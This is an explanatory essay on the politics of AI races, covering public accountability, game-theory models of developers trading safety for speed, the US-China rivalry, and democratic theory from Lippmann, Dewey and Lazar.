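# Are AI Races the Public's Business? Accountability, Public Opinion and the Politics of AI Competition

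## What the dispute is about and who takes which side

An AI race is a competition to be first to build or deploy more capable artificial intelligence. The term covers two simultaneous contests, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Both affect people who take no part in them, and politicians, executives, scholars and columnists disagree about whether the public should therefore have a say. Some think the competitors should set the pace of AI themselves, subject to the usual pressure from customers and courts. Others want the public to help set it, but disagree about what the public should want.

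In an interview broadcast in November 2025, the CBS journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with so few people making decisions about AI. The clip circulated again on social media a year later, and *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a column on the conservative American site Townhall, replied that nobody had elected the two men "and no one should have."

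### Two races

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In the United States, the contest for the lead is mostly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts this short list with dozens of Chinese developers. They include internet giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and some unlikely entrants. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within the month. Gul says these companies compete as hard with one another as with the Americans, so firms are racing within both countries as well as between them.

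The US government competes with China by limiting sales of advanced chips to the country, and has recently tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware, linked the rental rules to reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed its releases. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. President Xi Jinping said there that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

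The White House also announced at the summit that it would now call AI "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. This is confusing, since researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that does not yet exist and would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from six months to a year and a half. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, "maybe a year and a half." David Sacks, the technology investor who served as Trump's AI czar and went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has estimated six to nine months and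 concluded from this that "every month counts."

Oddly, people cite these very different numbers in support of the same policy. A lead of eighteen months would leave plenty of room to slow down, yet Trump ruled that out. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, encountered something similar on a visit to Washington. People there said they would feel more comfortable slowing AI development if the United States were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the obstacle is mostly anxiety about losing, which no benchmark score will relieve.

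People now cite the race between states when they argue about the race between firms. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman agreed within hours, and so did Elon Musk of xAI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, explains why agreement among chief executives does not stop the race. The domestic race takes place within the international one, and American companies and officials respond to proposals for binding rules by pointing to China. The international race thus becomes the "best excuse" for the domestic one. When somebody says that "we" cannot slow down, it may be unclear whether "we" means a company or a country.

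### Three questions that people run together

In much of the public debate, people argue that AI will change our lives, so we should have a say, and that we must therefore speak up before it is too late. Each of these three claims can be true without the others.

Whether an AI race affects ordinary people is a question of fact about accidents, jobs, electricity and the balance of military power. Bystanders are people who bear the consequences of a race without competing in it. The issue is how much the competitors' hurry affects them, beyond what AI would have done to them at a slower pace.

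Facts about harm cannot settle whether the competitors owe those people reasons and a say. Political theorists use the term "all-affected principle" for the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Public justification is a more modest demand, which requires giving those subject to a power reasons for its use that they could accept, or at least assess. A company might meet the second demand but not the first by fully explaining its decisions while giving the people affected no say in them.

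People also disagree about what the public should have a say in. Amodei has written that "society must have a say in how this technology is used." In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude, but Lovely considers the exercise little more than market research because the company remained free to ignore their answers. Someone can want the public to have a say in how schools use chatbots and still be for or against giving it a veto over training the next model.

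Whether public attention changes the outcome of an AI race is a question about cause and effect, and the answer could be yes even if nobody owes the public anything. Sacks, for example, sees no need for the government to approve AI models on the public's behalf. Yet *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he worried that a "fit of pessimism" in Western countries, and the state laws that might result, could make America lose the race. His worry implies that public opinion can affect the outcome. Public attention could also have no effect even when people have every right to be heard. Opinions on AI may lean strongly in one direction and still have low salience, meaning that they have little influence on how people vote.

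The three questions need different evidence. Formal models of competing developers help answer what effects a race has, because they show who is harmed when developers rush. Political theory helps answer what competitors owe, because no measurement can establish a duty, though the public record then shows how far developers and governments have explained themselves. Surveys, experiments, elections and the history of earlier technologies mostly help answer whether public attention matters. They show what people want, what changes their minds, and whether anyone in power acted as a result.

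### Four positions

Sacks is the most prominent defender of leaving the contest to markets and security officials. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, he publicly replied "go ahead." The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported his argument that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace, so they can change it without anyone's permission. He added that they have selfish reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a truly damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability. He wrote that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. Two months earlier, in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he had written "This is how you lose the AI race" in response to proposals for the government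 to approve models before release.

Those two statements are more compatible than they seem, because Sacks accepts a company choosing to slow down but objects to a government forcing it to. On this view, the state keeps the narrower role of watching for threats to national security. The Trump administration's 2025 policy document *America's AI Action Plan* accordingly combines innovation led by the private sector with federal evaluation of the most capable models for security risks.

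A Townhall column made the philosophical argument that voting is good for giving people a voice and a way to remove those who govern them, but not for finding right answers, and that voters who fear change would stop most of it. Markets already let people steer technology through what they buy. But markets reflect only customers' choices, and many people affected by a technology are not customers. Liability can also protect these people, since the victim of a cyberattack can sue without having bought the product, but only after the damage is done.

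Townhall also conceded a point that its opponents could use, saying that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches." Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, sees AI as that kind of question. In *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026), she describes a handful of companies that control the chips, the cloud services, the models and increasingly what people see, and asks whom they answer to. Much of the dispute is about whether a frontier developer is more like a manufacturer or a government.

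People who take the second view tend to argue that citizens must be heard because they bear the risks of the race. Mackenzie Austin's argument in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) starts from Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things happening in exchange for the technology's benefits. Altman is making that trade for other people, even if it may be a reasonable one. Austin objects that a few executives and officials settle such matters in private meetings, with no political accountability, and asks for arrangements that are representative, transparent and accountable. A year earlier, in *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge similarly argued that if societies let the "titans of tech" choose what to build, the results will serve private gain over public good.

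A commentary published after the American midterm elections, The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, went further and called for a pause in developing the most advanced models. It argued partly that no other industry may judge the safety of its own products before selling them. The claim is too broad, since American makers of dietary supplements do roughly this, but it is true of medicines and airliners, the comparison most critics have in mind.

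Landemore and Tang propose the most ambitious remedy, a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of companies and governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Part of their case concerns trust more than rights. They argue that rivals will slow down together only if each believes the others are doing the same, and that a rival government cannot get that confidence from inspectors who are invited by the companies and apply limits the companies wrote.

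Trump holds a third position, that citizens have a stake in their own country winning. His administration promises in its plan that victory will bring prosperity and security "for the American people," and he says he refuses to brake because America leads and should stay ahead. Sacks agrees with him on this too. In remarks reported by the government-technology site MeriTalk, he said that defeat would shift the world's balance of power in a very unfavourable way. On this view the race is the public's business in the way that a war is, but the public need not have a say in it. Someone can believe that every American gains from victory and still leave the running of the race to companies and officials, which is how Sacks holds both this position and the one about markets.

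Austin and Trump therefore agree that ordinary people have a large stake in the race, but they want opposite policies. The remedy is to slow down, inspect and consult if the main danger to citizens is an accident or loss of control caused by haste, but to remove rules, build power stations and keep going if the main danger is an authoritarian rival getting there first. The claim that the public should care about the AI race does not settle which of these policies the public should support.

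Amodei tries to hold both positions. He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to their pace, partly to make time for public deliberation. But he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the slowdown must not sacrifice the American lead, which he wants kept as large as possible so that there is room to slow down. This position is coherent, but it depends on somebody eventually deciding that the lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, and Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that nobody there is ready to say how large that is.

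Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic-technology organisation Code for America, thinks this is the wrong debate. In Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question*, she argues that most Americans meet AI as a new tool at work, a data centre on the local grid, or an automated system that helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or food assistance, and that they care more about who benefits from AI than who wins the race. Her criticism applies both to people who want to slow AI development and to those who want to speed it up, because slower development would not by itself lower anyone's electricity bill or fix a faulty benefits system. She prefers modest examples, such as California's study of AI's effects on employment, or New Jersey's chatbot for state employees, which about 20,000 of them have used.

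James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes the harsher version of the argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. O'Sullivan describes talk of a race and of coming superintelligence as a way of shutting down democratic debate, because it makes restraint look unpatriotic and draws attention away from warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already direct. Others keep the word "winning" but redefine it. The day before the administration published its plan, the advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* that winning matters only "if the American people are the winners," by which it meant shared prosperity and technology that people can understand and trust.

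Renteria is probably right about what most people notice first, but her question is harder to separate from the one she wants to drop. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose 17 percent worldwide in 2025, against 3 percent for electricity demand as a whole. Daly argues that residents need a say when a company proposes to build a data centre nearby. The Trump administration's plan makes American dominance in AI depend on a vastly larger power supply. A family wondering about its electricity bill may not care which company or country is ahead, but may still be paying some of the cost of the race.

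## Who bears the risk when competitors hurry

A developer that skips a month of safety testing gains a month on its rivals. If the untested system goes badly wrong, both the rivals and people who were never in the race suffer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small game-theory model of this trade-off between speed and safety. The paper began as an eight-page technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Economists are still extending it.

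### Caution as a handicap

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose s = 0.9, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

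Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's perfectly safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a random capability between zero and a ceiling, µ. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping precautions gains them little. When µ is close to zero, the winner depends on who takes the fewest precautions, and every team ends up taking none.

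Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up would still rather lose than take the risks needed to win. If the top two teams are exactly equal, neither takes any precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

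The table works out the chance of disaster from these formulas for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

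More surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, but that result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a team slightly behind might still come first. Unless small leads are very decisive, the race is then safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because rivals who discover a wide gap compete less. Their example is American missile-building in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four.

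Secrecy looks even worse if competitors can respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. They find that hidden progress makes it harder to keep both firms slow, since one can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong's 2013 paper, teams choose once and cannot react, and anyone who cites it to argue that AI companies should keep their progress secret is relying on that simplification.

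### The person outside the race

The model does not include a bystander, but it is easy to add one. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose two equally capable teams, both with e = 1, choose a safety level of s = 0.95. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A bystander who benefits equally from either team's success expects 0.95. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.80, it is certain to win, so its expected payoff rises to 0.80, while the bystander's falls to 0.80. The other team now expects nothing, so it makes the same cut. Each team again has an even chance of winning, but now expects only 0.40.

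Both teams are now worse off, because neither has a better chance of winning than at the start, and the risk of disaster has risen from 5 to 20 percent for everyone. The first team took its extra risk for a better chance at the prize, but the bystander had no such chance and no part in the decision. The teams also have no reason to stop at 0.80, because either could win outright by cutting to 0.79.

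The bystander might also benefit from speed. Someone with a serious illness may reasonably want powerful AI sooner if they expect it to produce a cure. In this example, earlier arrival would have to make a successful AI about 19 percent more valuable to the bystander to offset the extra danger. The model leaves out this benefit because it treats success as equally valuable whenever it comes.

But many citizens care which side wins, especially in a race between states. A citizen with e = 0.2 would be somewhat unhappy to see the rival country win. That citizen values a perfectly safe rival victory at 0.8, and so would accept up to a 20 percent risk of disaster to have the home country win instead. A person's e is the largest risk of disaster they would accept to avoid a safe victory by the other side. If the rival's AI carried a 10 percent risk of its own, the citizen with e = 0.2 would accept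 a risk of up to 28 percent.

A mildly patriotic citizen can be worse off when their country cuts corners, even if doing so guarantees a win. Suppose the two teams in the example are countries. With both at 0.95, a citizen with e = 0.2 expects 0.855. If the home country cuts to 0.80 and is sure to win, that citizen expects only 0.80. Only citizens with e above about 0.32 gain from the cut, and once the rival makes the same cut, every citizen is worse off than at the start, however much they wanted to win.

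Trump and Austin's disagreement over the race with China could be partly about how large e is, or ought to be, for an American. Surveys can measure how much citizens say they want their country to lead. The answer seems easier for the race between firms. OpenAI's shareholders care a lot whether OpenAI or Google wins, but most other people have little reason to. Citizens might therefore accept some danger to keep their country ahead, but very little to help one American company beat another.

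### Whether there is anything to win

Enmity only makes sense if losing does some harm. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that losing usually does a country very little harm. Edison got rich from electricity, but America gained no lasting advantage, and every developed country now has electric light. Benz and Ford made fortunes from cars, but Toyota later became just as important. Computers made Jobs and Gates rich, yet the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

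These examples also show that the two kinds of race can have very different stakes, since a contest can offer a real prize to the firms in it and almost none to their home countries. Ford had a lot to gain from beating other carmakers, but the citizens of countries without a Ford got cars anyway.

Alexander's main exception is nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or does not. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being behind means having a slightly worse version. That comparison would fail if AI could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. Alexander was sceptical of this, and added that nobody would then have time to check whether the AI still did what its makers wanted. He therefore thinks people contradict themselves when they dismiss the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology but also insist that their country must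 win.

However, I see no contradiction in one middle position, which Alexander partly concedes when he says that AI "might tip the balance of a badly timed war."

 A temporary lead would be enough for people living through that war, even if the loser caught up two years later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race needs a definite goal, which is why "there is no GDP race", and that the only plausible goal in an AI race is a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at all or nearly all mental work.) Such a lead may be hard to get. Being a single step ahead might not be enough, even if a much larger lead might be, and competitors can close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this is not conclusive, since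 AI could also strengthen the leader's defences. But if the lead is worth less than people think, it justifies taking less risk.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the special case in which coming first in AI is worth an enormous amount. They find that dividing the same resources among more firms then shifts resources from safety to speed. Competition in general often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, as an account of their work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, acknowledges.

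### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

Competitors would also suffer from a disaster, so they might take more care as the potential damage grows. The newer models give different results on this, mostly because their assumptions about the rival differ.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2. When c is smaller than the gain, the countries face a prisoner's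 dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both might prefer to keep to the normal pace together. When c is larger, keeping to the normal pace together is stable if each country trusts the other to do it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much bleaker. In his model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter either player from racing, because the loss falls on both equally and cancels out when either decides whether to wait. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is already racing.

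The two results are more compatible than they seem. In the RAND model, too, a country whose rival has accelerated incurs c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its decision. The models mainly disagree about whether a country should assume its rival will race. Both also assume that one reckless competitor is enough to create the full danger. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption and note that the game would change if two countries racing were more dangerous than one. Each country's own haste would then add to the risk it faced.

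Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage, and Sacks similarly argues that liability already keeps AI companies careful. But in Tan's model, the liability that removes the problem is twice the loss one player suffers in the catastrophe. No company could pay that after a global disaster, and Tan concedes that nobody could enforce the penalty after an existential catastrophe. He thinks the threat would still deter companies beforehand.

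*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, adds the possibility that nobody builds the AI, which the 2013 model leaves out. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. That ratio could be very different for a citizen and a head of government. A citizen who would gain a tenth as much as the leader from winning, but lose just as much in a disaster, should prefer the pause once the risk passes about 1 percent.

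Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a pause on superintelligence can serve both states' interests, particularly if the winner's advantage is modest. Closely matched states are the most tempted to race. Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. A more important caution is that the paper's figure for the risk of disaster from racing, 15 percent, is a judgement drawn from surveys of experts who disagree widely.

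In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and in between they may do either. However, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so a danger small enough for a profit-seeking company to ignore could still be unacceptable to people who could lose their lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted society's losses.

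All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paired online volunteers to play a race game. Each volunteer played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all earnings from the game. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

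The researchers had predicted that players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent would be more careful than those facing 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Among the 338 people they analysed, players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. Players risked only their own money, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more or less careful if a stranger had to pay for their mistakes.

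### What the numbers rest on

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three frontier developers during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

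This result depends on assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and adjusts how strongly they respond to competition to match. The model therefore estimates how much of the haste comes from rivalry if companies race this fast, not whether they will. Averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes, rivalry for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If that risk is below about 12 percent, no amount of rivalry reproduces the assumed speed.

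Gan's more useful result for policy is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are a little more hopeful about a company that can convincingly commit to caution, since they expect its competitors to slow down too. But they also find that firms in a large enough market will race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

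Gan's calculation also leaves out the public. His common rule maximises the three companies' combined expected gain, and he says that it excludes both benefits to consumers and losses to everyone else. People who would lose far more than a company's value in a catastrophe might want to take longer than 69 months, but people waiting for a medicine might want to go faster.

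## Whether those affected by a race are owed reasons and a say

A new bakery may put the one across the road out of business. The old baker suffers a real loss, but hardly anyone thinks he should get a vote on the new shop. Models of hurried developers show that a race can harm people outside it, but that alone does not prove that the competitors owe those people anything. If they do, it must be because of something about the harm or about the power of the people causing it. Political thinkers disagreed about what creates such an obligation long before AI, most famously in the 1920s.

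### The deaf spectator and the blood feud

The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925), in *The phantom public*, compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who struggles to stay awake. Taxes and occasional wars remind the citizen that public affairs affect him, but he cannot follow them. Lippmann did not blame him. Although watching public business was Lippmann's job, he could not find time to form a worthwhile opinion on every question, and he had never met a president or a professor who could.

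He also doubted that education would help. One civics textbook he read covered twelve problems of city government in eleven pages, without explaining how someone with a job and children could keep up with them all. The problems would also have changed by the time the pupils grew up.

Lippmann thought citizens are outsiders to almost everything they vote on. Insiders do the work, and outsiders can only approve or disapprove of it. He therefore thought the public should stay out of the substance of a dispute. In a crisis, it should look for simple signs of which side is willing to follow a workable rule and which just wants its own way, and support the former.

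Citizens could play a modest role in a race between firms. Few voters can judge whether a company tested a model well enough before release, but voters can tell whether the company lets independent inspectors check its tests or asks everyone to take its word. A voter with no opinion about the right pace of AI development could still insist that companies race under common rules.

Lippmann's account fits AI badly in one respect. He expected the public to step in after something had visibly gone wrong and help end the crisis. In the 2013 model of a race to build AI, the disaster happens when the winner uses its AI, and nobody can intervene afterwards. Lippmann also thought that when unaccountable power causes no crisis, the public never challenges it first but can help somebody who does. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider later built a theory of politics on how such fights draw in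 spectators.

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in a series of lectures in 1926, which became *The Public and Its Problems*. He started from the effects of people's actions rather than from what citizens know, as Lippmann had. Dewey called dealings between two people private if they affect only those two. When the effects on others are serious and lasting enough to need systematic control, those others make up a public. For example, a conversation between two merchants stops being private if they use it to plan a monopoly.

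Dewey also gave the example of the blood feud. An injury was once the victim's own affair, to avenge as he liked. But relatives on both sides joined in and the quarrel could last for generations, so the people caught up in it eventually set up ways to settle such disputes.

A race between firms easily passes Dewey's test if haste endangers other people. In the earlier example of two equally capable developers, one developer cut its precautions and left the bystander worse off, although the bystander had dealt with neither of them. The old baker's loss is different because it comes from customers freely choosing other bread, and most societies have decided that this sort of loss needs no control. But whether a harm is "serious enough to need control" is a judgement on which people like Sacks and Austin disagree.

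Even if the race is the public's business, that does not mean anyone should get a vote on it. Dewey expected officials to look after the people indirectly affected, and Lippmann could have accepted that. They disagreed more about whether citizens could ever do better. Dewey thought people who talked and investigated together could learn to recognise their common interests, while Lippmann thought they would always be outsiders. Dewey also thought people have to notice an action's effects before they can organise to control them. A developer that conceals a danger therefore keeps the people affected from forming a public.

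### Who would get a vote

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, is circular. Nobody can know whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, and that depends on who gets to vote. Suppose that only Americans vote on how fast to train a model, and they choose a pace that endangers people in Kenya. The Kenyans should have had a vote. But if they had voted, they might have stopped the training, in which case it would not have affected them and they would have had no claim to vote. Goodin avoided the circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

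Critics reject the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because it could give people all over the world a vote. For many decisions they have a point. Kenyans have no obvious claim to vote on chatbots in Ohio's schools. But giving everyone a say is much less absurd when a failure could kill people everywhere, because everyone is at risk. The difficulty is then mostly practical. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly for all of humanity would choose its members by lot, which gives people an equal chance of taking part without requiring billions of them to vote.

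Another way to soften the principle is to give people more say when they have more at stake. Someone living next to a planned data centre would then have more influence over its cooling system than someone in the next state. But this is harder to apply to the race itself, because to measure people's stakes we would first have to agree on how dangerous the race is, and the modellers who put a number on that danger had to assume that number.

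Under the rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, only those who must obey a decision get a vote on it. This explains why people vote on laws, which they can be punished for breaking, but not on everything that influences their lives. A frontier developer cannot order strangers to do anything, so they get no vote inside the company, however much its decisions affect them. The company's employees have a better claim, since they must follow its orders or leave. Citizens can still vote on the laws that the company has to obey.

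It is not always clear who is subject to a law. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a part in justifying and controlling them. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country leaves them plenty of other options, which he does not count as coercion. He also thinks democracy depends on people sharing enough of an identity to trust one another. The same disagreement could arise over AI, where American export rules threaten penalties against foreign companies that pass restricted chips on to China. Abizadeh's reasoning suggests that people in those companies' countries should have some say in the rules, while Miller could answer that the rules close off only one kind of sale.

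A nurse in Kenya neither votes in the United States nor lives under the Chinese government, but if the race ends in a global disaster, she is in as much danger as anyone in California or Beijing. If it ends well, she may get a cheap tool for diagnosing patients. She has a strong claim to a say in both countries' AI policies under the all-affected principle, but almost none under the all-subjected principle.

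Her absence could also change the outcome. The nurse may not care much which of two foreign countries wins, so her enmity, in the 2013 model's sense, could be close to zero. American and Chinese voters might each accept more danger to win. Even if both countries perfectly followed their own citizens' wishes, they could therefore race faster than the rest of the world would want. This argument fails if she strongly prefers one winner, as she might if, for example, she fears that the other would bully her country.

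### Reasons without a vote

Giving the nurse reasons would be much easier than giving her a vote. In the philosopher John Rawls's influential version of public justification, laws need support from reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies can all reasonably accept. If American officials applied a similar test to people abroad, "so that our country stays on top" would be a weak reason. They could argue more persuasively that a rival would use AI to threaten other countries, or that faster progress will cure malaria sooner, and the nurse could then ask for evidence.

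The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for a related duty. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone has power over others if they can shape those people's prospects, options or beliefs, and the others cannot do the same to them.
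2. Such power puts people at risk of wrongful interference, makes them less than equals, and weakens their collective control over their society.
3. A good purpose does not remove these objections. The powerful must also keep to proper limits and procedures, which Lazar calls legitimacy, and have a right to use the power, which he calls authority.
4. When the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, the right to use it must come from the people they govern, through a democratic process.
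5. People cannot enforce limits on power, or knowingly grant and withdraw it, unless they can find out who is using it and how.
6. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check that they are acting legitimately and with authority.

Some philosophers would reject Lazar's third step because they think using power wisely is enough. He answers that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator just because he is a dictator. Lazar also doubts that illegitimate rulers stay wise for long.

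Lazar supports the fifth step by imagining a town that lets a computer choose 100 special constables at random, notifies them privately, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. If the constable had authority, you would have some reason to obey. But nobody can confirm that the town appointed them, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give them any authority, because he sees openness as part of what makes power rightful.

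To meet this duty, Lazar thinks, decision-makers mostly need to tell citizens what rules they followed, what evidence they used, and who was responsible. They don't have to explain every decision to every affected person, and nobody needs to understand each calculation inside an AI model. A long document can still leave out what matters. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of its risks, but would not reveal what data it had used for training or how large the model was.

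Lazar also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A company might release a model early because a rival is about to release one, then later argue, correctly, that early release helped outside researchers find flaws. It would have justified the release without explaining how it made the decision. Anyone who wants to know how much racing affects safety needs that explanation, especially when the decision was bad.

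The weak point in applying Lazar's argument to a race between firms is the word "govern" in its fourth step. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A social media company does this when it decides which posts to remove, but a company that trains a larger model makes no rules for anyone. One could therefore accept Lazar's whole argument and still deny that it covers the pace of AI development.

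A developer that chooses how much testing to do also chooses how much danger everyone else must live with, much as regulators do when they set safety limits for a dam. The comparison is even closer when companies cooperate. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a common pace, they would be making a rule for most of an industry. So a pact to slow down would give the public a stronger claim to an explanation than a race would, even though the pact might be much safer.

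On Lazar's view, the American and Chinese governments owe explanations for their part in the race between states because they govern, but they owe them only to their own political communities. Lazar says that a country's military should explain its use of AI to representatives of the people it protects, and obviously not to its adversaries, even though its decisions may affect the adversaries most. Showing that the two governments also owe the Kenyan nurse an explanation would take a different argument, perhaps one that starts from the danger to her.

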